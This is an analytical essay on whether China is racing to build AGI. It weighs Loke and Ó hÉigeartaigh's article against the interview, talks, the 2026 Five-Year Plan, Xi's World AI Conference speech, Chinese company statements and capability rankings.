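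Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh also list steps on safety, including the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they call China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. Leading Chinese experts on AI science and policy launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, with a framework that called for international cooperation to prevent substantial risks from AI. CnAISDA may not be a full counterpart, because the experts had the government's support, while the British institute is part of a government department. CnAISDA is therefore weaker evidence of what the state will do.

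Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that the race to AGI is between U.S. companies. These companies use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home, and the idea that the winner takes all makes international cooperation harder. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote a paper about how technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race, including through newspaper advertisements and congressional hearings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on that paper. The research concerns American rhetoric, and the companies could be exaggerating for their own benefit and still be partly right about China.

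The two authors concede several obstacles to cooperation:

- Chinese models censor themselves on political subjects to satisfy regulators.
- Chinese companies influence international standards relevant to facial recognition and surveillance, which worries the U.S. government.
- The international network of AI safety institutes does not include Chinese institutions.
- The U.S. government has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there.
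- Some U.S. experts believe that export controls have themselves made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

The claim about policy advisers is the hardest to check, because Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh name none of them and do not explain how they arrived at "most". The case for cooperation also depends less on the rest of the argument than the article implies. The Cold War precedent on nuclear safety suggests that talks on AI risks could be worthwhile even if China were racing, and a government with no interest in AGI might still refuse to talk.

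### Loke's interview and talks

Loke recorded the two-part interview for Preparing for AI shortly after the November 2024 U.S. election, about ten months before the article. The show notes wrongly credit GLM-4 to Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a different company, 01.AI. The transcript puts many of the hosts' lines under Loke's name, so the points below come only from passages that are clearly Loke's answers.

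Asked when AGI would arrive, Loke said 2030 "might be possible", but warned that AI company leaders have a lot to gain from presenting AGI as imminent. Loke's view of the Chinese state was close to the article's. Loke thought the government was most interested in using AI in the physical economy, in sectors such as medicine and coal mining. Its slogan for innovation had become the "new whole-of-nation system", which Loke understood as an attempt to connect companies, universities and research institutes, with companies posing the questions and the market testing the answers. Loke no longer heard talk of leapfrogging the West.

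Loke's account of companies was different. In the interview, Loke singled out Zhipu for its "steadfast commitment to the AGI goal" and its determination to match OpenAI. The article mentions Zhipu only as the maker of a strong model and describes only American companies as racing. Loke may have changed position on Zhipu, but it seems more likely that Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh were thinking mainly about the state, since the policies they criticise target China as a country.

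In the second part, Preparing for AI asked about safety. Loke said Zhipu's chief executive had taken a serious interest in OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which had worked on aligning AI far more capable than people. Loke also described panels where the heads of Chinese AI start-ups debated whether to speed up development or be more cautious. Nearly all seemed concerned about the risks. The exception was the head of the internet security company 360, who thought China must not be left behind.

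Loke also compared two expert proposals for a national AI law. One would treat the computing power used in training as a sign of high risk. It would also require AGI developers to invest in alignment, test their systems regularly and report the results to designated bodies. The other was broader and would require every developer of a foundation model (a large model on which others build products) to report on safety. Some Chinese legal experts therefore took AGI seriously enough to write rules for it, though they did not necessarily expect it soon. Loke cautioned that neither proposal was final.

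The Toronto talk, *Debunking the US-Chinese AGI Race*, had a blunter title than the article. Trajectory Labs, the organiser, said in its notice that the talk would explain how China was responding to Silicon Valley's race and why it saw AI development differently. The talk is undated. It probably came before the MATS fellowship, but it could have come before or after the article. Trajectory Labs wrote the notice in advance, so it is evidence only of what Loke planned to say.

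Loke later gave another talk there as a MATS fellow. According to Trajectory Labs' *Open-weight LLMs*, its subjects included how China came to lead in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and what technical and governance measures these models now need. This is more a change of subject than of opinion. Across the interview, article and notices, her view of the Chinese government is fairly constant, while her view of Chinese companies is less settled.

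### What China's leaders intend

People who say China is racing to AGI may mean that its leaders are determined to build AGI first, that Chinese companies are trying to build it, or that Chinese models are close to American ones. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. This is the obvious objection to the article's argument about China's leaders, and Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not discuss it there. In the interview, Loke called the statement the government's strongest on generative AI up to then, and stressed that it asked for both development and the prevention of risks. Calling for attention to a technology is also some way short of setting a target for it.

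The objection became stronger in March 2026, when China's legislature approved a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced today's methods are the only route. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Concordia AI similarly found the reference notable but brief. It thought the government was still concentrating on nearer-term uses, with much of the wording taken almost unchanged from the AI+ Initiative.

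Even the translation of 通用人工智能 as "AGI" is disputed. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argued that the term is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and had been in Chinese plans since 2017. Another comment pointed out that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, which sets priorities at the highest level. Both points seem fair. The phrase is older and vaguer than "AGI" suggests, but its inclusion in the five-year plan gives officials a new reason to act on it.

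Readers have also disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes it as remarkably subdued on AI, given how well Chinese companies were doing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises its promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The plan is probably best read as aiming for world leadership in AI without making AGI the goal.

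Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 mostly fits the article's argument. Xi attended in person for the first time, and Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, called the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi did not mention AGI. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he promoted the AI+ Initiative, the upgrading of traditional industries and help for developing countries, and said that AI must always remain under human control.

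Xi also called for better measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Arcesati doubted that it showed concern about alignment as safety researchers abroad understand it. Sheehan warned that the Chinese phrase can refer to loss of control by the state or in industry, as well as by humanity. He also thought a proverb near the end, about adapting to changing circumstances, might mean Xi was ready to change course if the technology did.

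Xi was speaking partly to foreign governments, which had good reason to prefer a China interested in sharing AI over one determined to dominate it. He spoke more competitively to the Politburo in April 2025. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which introduces the state media summary, reports that Xi stressed superiority in AI and better domestic chips. But even there he wanted applications to drive development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

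Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, or a private belief among leaders that AGI matters more than they admit. Spending is a useful check, because a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide completely. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer can point to the high-level meetings and investment commitments that followed DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic replies that most of the excitement went into applications, including air conditioners with DeepSeek built in, and that the state had not pooled its resources for AGI. The evidence so far favours the Skeptic on this point.

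### What Chinese companies pursue

The article is least convincing on companies. Zhipu talks about AGI, and so do DeepSeek and Alibaba, as Kyle Chan told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, although he thought China's overall approach was different from America's. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in a speech ten days after the article came out, describing AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. These are some of China's strongest developers, so it is hard to argue that only U.S. companies are trying to build AGI.

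In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian argues that "AGI" is often just a buzzword in Chinese business. Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles" and received flowers from ByteDance and Z.ai when it opened. American companies also have commercial reasons to use the word, so a fair comparison has to discount the claims of both countries' companies.

A shortage of money and chips may explain much of the difference in behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies have tighter capital, less access to advanced computing power and a smaller domestic market to profit from, and they respond by releasing open-source models, keeping costs low and developing applications quickly. Four U.S. companies alone had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. If scarcity keeps Chinese companies from racing, they might race once they had more chips.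 Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not separate this possibility from a lack of interest. The distinction matters for policy because supporters of export controls could accept nearly all of the article's evidence and conclude that the controls are working.

Another objection is that analysts may be looking for the wrong kind of race. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring alternative routes to AGI, including embodied AI, alongside the country's heavy investment in large models. The article's omission of this research, published four months earlier, is a real gap. The research shows that the state pays for work aimed at AGI, but not that the work is urgent or large enough to count as a race.

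### How close the capabilities are

Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models by March 10, 2026, according to a ranking that Caixin cites. In July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the World AI Conference, and the announcement alarmed U.S. policymakers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese models were approaching the frontier. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently said China was "trailing substantially". Bessent had a political interest in saying so, but both statements can be true if a large gap is narrowing.

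How the Chinese companies got so close is also disputed. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the U.S. Congress, notes accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai used large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the accusations are true, part of their progress depends on American models, and their scores may overstate how well they could do alone. Loke had said in the interview that Chinese companies short of funding had an incentive to game benchmarks, perhaps a stronger one than Western companies had.

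A small gap does not show that China's leaders want AGI, because a better model is also more useful in an office or factory. But it makes their intentions less reassuring than the article implies. Companies that improve their models for commercial reasons could come close to AGI without any national target. Success may also change leaders' views. Lu argued that Beijing treated foundation model safety as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as they caught up.

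### Claims that need updating

The article's statement that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target is still defensible, but anyone repeating it should now mention the Five-Year Plan. The work on an AI law that the article describes is weaker evidence of progress on safety than it seemed in 2025, because more than three years of work by the State Council had not produced one. On November 4, 2026, Caixin reported that China would speed up comprehensive AI legislation but still had no unified national law. In the interview, Loke said Chinese legal advisers had suggested that the government might prefer smaller, more flexible laws while it worked out the main one, and so far that has been a better guide to what China has done.

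The prospects for cooperation have improved in some respects. The U.S. and Chinese governments have resumed official talks on AI, and China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On November 6, China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing the organisation, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The organisation may do more for China's influence than for safety. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, saw it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance.

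Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh also predicted that the Chinese government's support for open-source AI was unlikely to weaken soon. Xi endorsed open source again in July, but only in a single line, which was less than Sheehan had expected from a government fully committed to it. Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict access to its open models, but could not tell whether the motive was safety or fear of losing technology to rivals.
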